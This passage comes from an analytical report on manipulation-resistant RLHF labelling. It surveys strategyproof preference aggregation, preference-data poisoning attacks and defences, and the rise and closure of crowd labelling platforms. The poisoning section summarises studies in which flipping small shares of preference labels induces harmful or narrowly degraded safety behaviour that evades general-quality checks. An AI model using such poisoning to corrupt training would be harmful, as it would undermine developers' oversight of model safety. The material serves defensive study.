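Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study labellers who misreport their preferences to steer how the finished chatbot behaves. They prove that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof, including one designed to protect the worst-off labeller. One of their examples has two labellers and two possible chatbots. In a version about family duties, the first labeller might care only about practical help and the second only about respect for the father.

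| | Balanced chatbot | Practical chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the first labeller | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Value to the second labeller | 0.50 | 0 |
| Total, both honest | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Reported total, if the first labeller claims to dislike respect | 0.50 | 0.75 |

If both labellers are honest, the payer trains the balanced chatbot. If the first labeller pretends to object to respect, the practical chatbot has the higher reported total, so the payer trains that one instead. The first labeller's value rises from 0.50 to 0.75, and the second labeller gets no value. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case, a single strategic labeller can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad by claiming a strong preference on something nobody cares about.

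Making the rule strategyproof limits the welfare it can guarantee. Their main theorem is that with k labellers, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare in the worst case, however many labels it has. With five labellers, that is 20 percent. The proof turns the training problem into an election and applies the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result on manipulation in voting. A strategyproof method must either follow one fixed labeller or choose between two options fixed in advance. That labeller may want the opposite of what everyone else wants, and both options may be nearly worthless to everyone.

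To get around this, Kleine Buening and colleagues add an assumption and settle for approximate strategyproofness. Their method estimates each labeller's weights on the features separately and takes the median weight for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, it then picks the model with the best guaranteed result across the plausible values. Write n for the number of labels per person, k for the number of people and d for the number of features. Leaving out constants, slowly growing terms and factors for how well the labelled pairs cover the possible models, the guarantees are

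$$\text{gain from lying} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}, \qquad \text{loss of welfare} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Quadrupling the number of labels per person halves the possible gain from lying. However, the last term grows with the size of the crowd. If the payer doubles the number of people, each person has to supply four times as many labels to keep that term from growing, so the total number of labels rises eightfold. These are upper limits, and the method might do better in practice, but the paper reports no experiments. The added assumption is also strong, since the payer must be able to set every feature of the chatbot independently, so that any degree of warmth can go with any degree of bluntness.

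Wojtowicz and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about ordinary RLHF. They prove that pooled training has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as a lottery that draws a random labeller for each question and does what that person would choose. If labellers always click on the answer they prefer, however slightly, this lottery is strategyproof, meaning that no labeller can gain by lying. A lie matters only when the liar is drawn, and then it could only make the chatbot choose an answer the liar likes less.

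When labellers' choices are noisy, as the repeated-choice tests showed they are, a labeller can always gain influence by exaggerating. Suppose a labeller slightly prefers answers like A and would honestly click on them 60 percent of the time. By clicking on them every time, this labeller raises A's expected share of five labels by 8 percentage points. This manipulation is fairly mild, though. If everyone exaggerates, the payer loses the information about how strongly people feel and ends up with the lottery, in which each person has an equal say.

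The result depends on strong conditions. People's preferences must be linear in the chosen features, the training questions must resemble the ones users later ask, and the chatbot must pick each answer about as often as its score implies. The final stage of RLHF violates the last condition by pushing the chatbot towards the highest-scoring answer, and labellers can then benefit from lies like the one about Z.

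Wojtowicz and colleagues also measured what the lottery costs on real choices, compared with the best achievable average welfare.

| Choices about | Average lead of the majority | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 66 points | 15.7% |
| Chatbot answers | 60 points | 26.0% |
| Distributing donated food | 52 points | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 41 points | 41.8% |

These losses are far smaller than the theoretical worst case, which arises when a small group feels very strongly and a large majority has a slight preference the other way. None of the four datasets had this pattern. Losses were larger where people were more divided, so on a contested question such as filial duty the payer should probably expect a loss towards the bottom of the table.

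### Weighting labellers by their record

Hao and Duan's online method, which they first published in 2024 and extended in 2026, takes a different route to honesty. It depends, as noted earlier, on the platform finding out later what was true. Labellers state a probability instead of clicking, and after each round t the platform multiplies labeller i's weight by a factor that depends on their average squared error:

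$$w_i^{t+1} = w_i^t \left(1 - \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} (\hat{p}_{ij} - y_j)^2\right)$$

Here p̂ is the reported probability for each of m questions, y is 1 or 0 depending on the outcome, and α sets how fast weights change.

The squared error matters because labellers can gain by exaggerating under cruder rules. In Hao and Duan's example, a labeller gets a weight of 1 if their label is within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 if it is within 0.5, and nothing otherwise. Someone who believes that a road is congested with probability 0.6 has an expected weight of 0.3 if they report that belief and 0.6 if they report 0.8 instead. Under the squared rule, their expected error is lower for the honest report (0.24) than for the exaggerated one (0.28).

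Hao and Duan prove that honesty maximizes a labeller's long-run weight, and that the platform's average error approaches that of the best single labeller as rounds accumulate. The median doesn't guarantee this convergence because it never gives that labeller full control. If the later check is itself wrong with probability ε, a labeller's best report differs from their true belief by at most ε. Hao and Duan tested their method without human labellers. In a simulation with five labellers and 500 rounds, the most accurate one ended up with over 90 percent of the total weight. They also trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to judge whether radio channels were busy from radio sensors' signal reports, and their method beat five alternatives, including the median.

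Concentrating the weight makes sense for traffic and radio signals. But if a payer replaced the later check with its staff's opinion on family duties, the method would give nearly all the influence to the labeller who best predicts that opinion, and the payer would have spent $2,000 on a crowd to get back little more than its staff's own view.

### How few bad labels it takes

Early experiments found that small shares of corrupted data could change a trained model. In 2024, Baumgärtner and colleagues altered how a language model spoke about a chosen subject by adding corrupted comparisons equal to 1 to 5 percent of its preference data. The same year, Pathmanathan and colleagues reported that corrupting 0.5 percent of the data was enough to cause harmful behaviour under direct preference optimization, compared with at least 4 percent for training with a separate reward model.

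In the family-duties example, 0.5 percent is 50 of the 10,000 pairs. But such experiments usually let the attacker choose which comparisons to corrupt. A payer who assigns pairs at random and buys five labels for each gives an attacker much less control, unless the attacker runs many accounts.

Wrong labels can damage a reward model in an area narrow enough to escape notice. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained small reward models on about 102,000 pairs, mostly about safety. The models scored 92 and 95 percent on a standard safety test and 89 percent on a test of ordinary chat. When the researchers reversed a small share of the labels, chosen for their relevance to safety, the safety scores fell substantially but the chat scores hardly changed, so a payer who tracked only general quality would have missed the damage. Removing the pairs that looked most doubtful improved the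 safety scores.

Random errors are much less efficient, as Wu's experiment with randomly swapped labels showed.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) finds limits to what an attacker can do by reversing labels when training uses a fixed set collected beforehand. In its simplified model, each reversed label shifts the training by a fixed and limited amount, so the minimum number of reversals grows in proportion to how strongly the honest labels push training away from the attacker's goal. That push adds up across pairs, so doubling the dataset roughly doubles the minimum. An attacker with a given number of reversals therefore cannot reach some goals.

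In October 2026 the same researchers proposed a defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026). Their methods calculate in advance how much each pair would matter if someone had reversed its label, then remove the K pairs that would matter most, or reduce their weight, without trying to work out which labels are false. The payer has to supply K, an upper limit on the number of reversed labels. The researchers proved limits on how far the trained model can be from one trained on clean data, and tested the methods on three public preference datasets.

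Removing pairs helped most when the false labels were concentrated among the high-impact pairs. Reducing the weight of those pairs instead kept more of the data and gave a smoother compromise. Both defences distort the model somewhat even without an attack, because they discard honest labels or give them less weight. The guarantees apply to a simple class of models, and tests on more complex models are only preliminary.

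The distortion may be worse than it sounds for value labels. The pairs with the highest impact are those whose two answers differ most in the model's features. In the family-duties data, these could well include the pairs where duty and freedom conflict most sharply, from which the payer learns the most about what people value.

### When more labels help

As with unsettled labellers, buying more labels averages out random clicking but only makes a coordinated error look more certain. Suppose 55 percent of honest people prefer answer A about the father. In one crowd, a fifth of the labels come from people who click at random, so A's expected share is 54 percent. In another, a fifth come from a group that always chooses B, so A's expected share is 44 percent.

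| Labels on the pair | A wins the vote, a fifth random | A wins the vote, a fifth coordinated |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57% | 39% |
| 101 | 79% | 11% |
| 1,001 | 99% | under 0.1% |

Reliability weighting widens the gap in influence between random clickers and a group whose members always agree with each other. It gives the clickers little weight, while the group can look like the most reliable people in the crowd.

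Collecting more labels reduces a group's share of the dataset if the group can't supply more itself. A group that can supply only 2,000 labels contributes 20 percent of a dataset of 10,000 but 4 percent of one of 50,000. The extra labels have to come from other people, though, and when anyone can join and is paid per label, the group can earn money by supplying those too.

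## What happened on open labelling platforms

The payer in the family-duties example is invented, but real companies have paid open crowds for similar work. Each combined an identity check, a payment rule and some form of quality control. Several closed or changed course in 2026. They published much more about their rules than about how good their labels were.

### Mechanical Turk left quality to the payer

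Amazon launched Mechanical Turk in 2005 as a marketplace for small jobs such as labelling pictures and answering surveys, usually for a few cents each. According to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026), Amazon's documentation put the workforce at more than 500,000 people in 190 countries. Amazon hasn't said how many were still active at the end.

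Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk were largely pseudonymous to the people paying them, but not to Amazon. The platform's *FAQs* list the name, address and tax details that workers had to supply, and describe an automated identity check that workers could not appeal. Its *Participation Agreement* allowed each worker one account and banned robots and scripts. Amazon also capped the number of tasks a worker could do in a day, partly to make automation harder, and held new workers' earnings for at least ten days.

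This is a sensible compromise for value labels, because the payer gets some assurance that accounts belong to different people without collecting anyone's documents. However, workers who used the site's contact form to question a rejection gave the payer their name and email address. Disputing a 4-cent rejection could therefore have let the payer link a worker's name to their answer to a question about religion or family.

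Amazon left quality control to the payer. In its agreement, it disclaimed any duty to screen workers and any control over the quality of tasks. Payers had 30 days to approve or reject each piece of work, and workers got nothing for rejected work. Payers owned the work as soon as it was done, so they could apparently refuse to pay for a label and still keep it. The agreement required "good cause" for a rejection, but Amazon took no responsibility for settling disputes.

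Suppose the payer had rejected every family-duties label that went against the majority of five, and 70 percent of people preferred the same answer in each pair. A careful labeller who always preferred the popular answer would have had about 8 percent of their labels rejected, while one who always preferred the other answer would have had about 65 percent rejected. Rejections also affected access to other payers' work, because Amazon used approval rates, among other data, to grant the Masters status that some payers required.

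Workers also complained about the controls. Kauffman (2026), who worked on the platform and later organized its workers, recalls mass rejections, suspensions caused by faulty algorithms, and bans on people who shared an internet address with a family member in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*. Computer Weekly's *Amazon Mechanical Turk workers suspended without explanation* (2024) reported that hundreds of American workers lost access from May 2024, probably because of a fault in Amazon's payment system. These workers lost their income when the software used to enforce the rule of one account per person went wrong.

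Researchers ran many useful experiments on the platform and built well-known datasets with it, but recent studies found far more suspected AI use there than on its rivals in 2025 and 2026. Those studies measured survey answers, so they don't give an error rate for labels.

Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers on July 30, 2026, announced the closure in late August and closed the marketplace on September 30. It gave no specific reason, saying only that the decision followed "an assessment". TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) connects the closure to AI systems that can now do simple data tasks and to competition from specialist companies. Both explanations are plausible. Krista Pawloski, a worker and organizer, told CNBC that the platform had been declining for years as Amazon put less into it, though some insurance and travel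 companies still relied on it.

Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* (2026), updated after the platform closed, state that customers also can no longer use its workers through two other Amazon services, SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, and Amazon named no replacement.

### Yupp paid people to compare chatbots

Yupp was closer to the family-duties example, because it paid members of the public to choose between chatbot answers. It launched in June 2025 with $33 million from investors led by a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Users typed any prompt, saw answers from two or more models, picked the best and said why. Yupp sold the preference data to AI companies.

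Users spent credits on prompts and earned them by giving feedback. A prompt cost 50 credits by default, according to Bankless' *Yupp*. Tom's Guide's *This AI chatbot pays per prompt* describes digital scratch cards that paid up to about 250 credits after each round of feedback. A thousand credits were worth $1, and users could withdraw at most $10 a day and $50 a month. The minimum balance for cashing out was 5,000 credits according to Tom's Guide and 6,000 according to Bankless.

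If the average card paid 125 credits, a user made 75 credits, or 7.5 cents, on each comparison. That is nearly twice the fee in the family-duties example but a small fraction of the $1 or more that Lambert cites as the cost of an ordinary human preference label. Yupp also had to pay for the models that wrote the answers.

The payment rule had one strength for value labels, which was that nothing in the published terms tied pay to a particular answer. A user with unusual views on filial duty had no obvious reason to hide them. It is less clear whether the rule rewarded care. SiliconANGLE's *Yupp launches with $33M to build crypto-incentivized AI evaluation platform* (2025) reported that better feedback would earn more credits, but the Tom's Guide reviewer mainly noticed that ticking more feedback options paid more. Someone who wanted credits could have ticked several boxes without reading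 either answer. The reviewer also warned that equally useful feedback could earn very different amounts.

The incentive to open extra accounts was strong. *Yupp.ai Review*, a user's post on the blogging site Steemit, mentions a joining bonus of 5,000 credits and, for some users, another 5,000 for each new user they referred. The post includes its writer's referral link, so it is a weak source. If the figures are right, a new account needed only another 1,000 credits, or about 14 comparisons, to reach even the higher cash-out minimum and collect $6. The monthly cap applied to each account separately, so a person with several accounts could earn more than the cap.

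Yupp may have had good defences. The same post complains that cash-outs were often "temporarily unavailable" and that users had to show they were "responsible" over time, without saying how. This could have been a fraud check, a cash shortage or a technical fault. Payout services such as PayPal also run their own identity checks, which would have made extra accounts harder to use.

No published figures seem to show how many accounts Yupp banned, how many belonged to the same people, or how often users made the same choice twice. In *Investing in Yupp*, a16z crypto, an investor in the company, claimed that "no one can manipulate the rewards or results", but this is a description rather than a measurement. Yupp recorded signed preference data on a blockchain, which can show that nobody altered a choice after the user made it, but not that the user read the answers or had only one account.

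Pankaj Gupta, Yupp's co-founder and chief executive, acknowledged at the launch that one user's feedback might be unreliable, but argued that data from millions of users would create a powerful signal. As with any average, this works only if users' errors aren't biased in one direction.

Response speed may have skewed the votes. The University of Waterloo's profile *Professor Jimmy Lin, AI researcher and Yupp chief scientist* (2025) mentions that Yupp's evaluations revealed "strong user preferences for speed". *Worth the Wait?* (2026), a study of a French comparison site, points out that the way an answer arrives is a confound if the votes are meant to measure the text. Speed matters to someone choosing a chatbot, but a payer studying family duties can't learn voters' views about fathers from their preference for the faster model.

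Yupp announced its closure on March 31, 2026, less than ten months after its launch. It had reportedly attracted 1.3 million users and several AI laboratories as paying customers. Telecom Live's *A16z-backed Yupp AI shuts down operations; here is why* reports that Gupta blamed a lack of strong product-market fit, meaning too little demand for the product. In a press report reposted by Infinity Compliance, he also cited the rise of agentic systems, in which models use tools to carry out tasks. Developers learn less about how well such systems work from comparing two pieces of text. Yupp returned its remaining money to investors.

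People also compare chatbots without pay on the French site compar:IA. The French government runs it as a public service that requires no account, and many schools and universities use it. By July 2026 it had released roughly 208,000 human reactions, according to *What Wins a Vote?* (2026). Unpaid voters have no financial reason to click at random, but the lack of accounts makes it hard to tell whether one person has voted repeatedly.

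Outsiders can examine these votes because the government publishes them. *What Wins a Vote?* found that the answer labelled A won 49.9 percent of the time, so voters were not simply choosing the first answer in large numbers. Random clicking would produce nearly the same figure, so the check detects only one kind of carelessness. Nobody outside Yupp could run even this check on private data.

### Sapien took deposits and dropped the basic tasks

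Sapien, a blockchain-based labelling platform, tried to make careless work cost labellers money. Under the original terms in Sapien's *Proof of Quality*, labellers had to stake, or lock up, some of the company's own token, also called SAPIEN, before doing complex tasks. A labeller with a higher reputation then reviewed each piece of work. Masters reviewed Experts, Experts reviewed Contributors, and Contributors reviewed Trainees.

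Labellers earned a reward if the reviewer approved their work. If the work failed review, Sapien could slash their deposit, keeping part or all of it. Labellers who occasionally did a task poorly got a warning, retraining or a temporary restriction. Those with repeated problems could lose up to 25 percent of the deposit, and those who committed fraud or acted maliciously could lose all of it and be permanently removed. Reviewers who approved bad work could also lose money, which gave them a reason not to approve their friends' work without checking it.

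These rules are reasonable for tasks with a right answer, but for value labels they spread the opinions at the top of the hierarchy downwards. In the crowd from the earlier examples, 70 percent of people share one outlook on family duties and 30 percent hold the opposite view. If the reviewers all belonged to the majority and approved only the labels they would have chosen themselves, they would approve 68 percent of the majority's honest labels and 32 percent of the minority's. If promotion required 12 approvals out of 20, about 590 of 700 majority labellers would move up, but only about 3 of 300 minority labellers. The newly promoted would then review everyone below them.

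The promotion threshold is invented. A good reviewer might approve a choice they disagreed with, but a reviewer who sees only a click has little to judge it by except their own opinion, and risks a fine for being too lenient.

Deposits also favoured people with money. Someone who locked up 250 tokens for 30 days earned 1.004 times the basic reward, while someone who locked up 2,500 for a year earned 1.5 times the basic reward. For a label with a basic fee of 4 cents, the second person would have earned 6 cents. Anyone who withdrew early lost 20 percent of the deposit and any accrued bonus.

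The deposit was in a token whose price could fall, and the labeller carried that risk. Suppose a labeller bought 1,000 tokens at 10 cents each and locked them up for a year in return for 20 percent more pay. If the price halved, the deposit would lose $50. At 4 cents a label, the extra pay would cover that loss only after 6,250 labels, or about 69 hours of careful reading. A labeller who supplied fewer would lose money on the arrangement, even if all the work was honest.

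In March 2026, Sapien (2026) announced that it was retiring its app and building a new one for AI developers. Labellers lost access to tasks at once, and those with missing payouts had less than a week to report them. In May, Sapien said it would no longer require deposits on every project and would focus on skilled reviewers in fields such as security, robotics and medical imaging. It added that the old model of earning money through basic weekly tasks "isn't coming back in its previous form". Sapien was also reconsidering its penalty for early withdrawal after user complaints.

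The new service checks work that someone else has done. The buyer writes a rubric defining good work. Under the later version of Sapien's *Proof of Quality*, a panel of experts scores each item against the rubric from 0 to 100. The system then combines their scores into one and permanently records the result on a blockchain. Sapien's *Proof-of-Quality* adds that larger deposits give a reviewer's judgment more weight, and that reviewers who match the consensus earn rewards while the others lose some or all of their deposits. Kleros offers its jurors much the same terms.

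Suppose five reviewers score how respectful answer A is to the father. Four of them have deposited 100 tokens each and give it 80, while the fifth has deposited 600 and gives it 20. If the system weighted each score by deposit, the average would be 44, closer to the fifth reviewer's score than to the other four. With equal deposits it would be 68, and neither average would show that the reviewers disagreed.

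A rubric makes the task clearer. If the buyer defines respect as "mentions the father's own wishes", reviewers can check the text for that instead of relying on their feelings about parents. This suits the aim that Coyne calls extension, but the labels can't show what the public thinks respect requires, because the buyer has already defined it.

Sapien reported in May that its first partners had completed their trial runs, but gave no error rates. It also doesn't seem to have published how many deposits it slashed under the old system, or how often the labellers it penalised turned out to be right. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether deposits made labellers more careful or just kept poorer people out.

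Sapien still uses deposits. It describes a later programme in which people can put tokens in a shared vault and withdraw them after 24 hours. They risk slashing only if they choose to lock tokens behind a particular reviewer. In principle, this could let a skilled reviewer with no savings work using someone else's deposit, but the backer would then want that reviewer to match the consensus.

### Token bounties and paid votes

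Sahara AI, another blockchain company, opened its labelling platform to the public in July 2025 and offered bounties in its own token. As with Sapien's deposits, labellers carried the risk that the token's price would fall. It is hard to establish how accurate the labels were or how many separate people supplied them, because the company doesn't appear to have published figures that outsiders could check.

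Optimism, a network for cheaper transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, tried paying for participation instead. Its token holders can vote online on the network's rules and spending, or assign their votes to a delegate. In 2023 it gave extra tokens to people who had assigned their votes, with a bonus if the delegate had voted. The reward didn't depend on how the delegate voted, so nobody had to guess the popular answer to earn it.

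Paying people regardless of what they choose is the right principle for questions of value, and a payer could apply it to labels. But a delegate can satisfy Optimism's rule by voting "yes" on everything. Higher turnout would show that the money attracted voters, but not that they had read the proposals. Bad decisions could also lower the value of the voters' own tokens, whereas a stranger who labels answers about family duties has no such reason to think carefully.

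### Why the market moved to vetted experts

| Platform | Condition for joining | What earned money | Who judged the work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | Identity and tax checks | Each approved task | The payer | Closed September 2026 |
| Yupp | An online account | Feedback, in varying amounts | Yupp | Closed spring 2026 |
| Sapien, original | A deposit for complex tasks | Each approved task | Higher-ranked labellers | Tasks ended March 2026 |
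| Sapien, current | Relevant expertise, sometimes a deposit | Matching the consensus | A panel using the buyer's rubric | Operating |
| compar:IA | None | Nothing | Nobody, vote by vote | Operating |

The explanation with the most support is that demand changed. In *Paid to use AI*, an analysis for the startup newsletter Failory, Nico argues that AI laboratories had shifted their spending towards data from specialists, including people with doctorates, by the time Yupp had built its crowd. Gupta's remarks about agents, Sapien's new focus and the growth of companies that recruit experts, such as Mercor, all fit this account. But much of the testimony comes from the companies themselves, and founders explaining a closure would probably rather blame the market than their product.

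Poor data quality may have contributed. The independent evidence for this comes almost entirely from surveys on Mechanical Turk, which had bad data for years before Amazon closed it, so bad data alone doesn't explain the timing of the closure. There is no comparable evidence on whether data quality at Yupp and Sapien was good or bad.

Fraud is even harder to assess. Yupp's reported bonuses gave people a good reason to open false accounts, and some very likely did, but that doesn't show fraud was common enough to drive buyers away. Companies rarely publish how often people cheat them, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that there was no fraud.

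Ordinary business problems could explain Yupp's closure on their own. It gave away access to expensive models, paid people to use them, and needed AI companies to cover both costs. Nico suggests that users also lost interest, because comparing answers is fun at first but most people eventually want one system that works. Yupp still had money to return when it closed, so its founders seem to have decided that the business wouldn't grow enough to justify spending the rest.

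These causes can also contribute to one another. If a laboratory found that a third of its labels were careless, it might buy fewer, and this would look like weak demand to the platform's operators. To tell the causes apart, researchers would need to know why buyers left, what share of labels they had rejected, and how an open crowd and a vetted group judged the same pairs. None of the platforms that closed seems to have released this information.

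The move to experts is also weaker evidence about value labels than it might appear. In Sapien's new fields, mistakes can be serious and training helps people spot them. A radiologist can judge a scan better than a random member of the public, but has no special authority on whether the father should move in. Replacing the crowd with radiologists would probably reduce careless labelling of the family-duties pairs, but the labels would come from a much narrower group of people.
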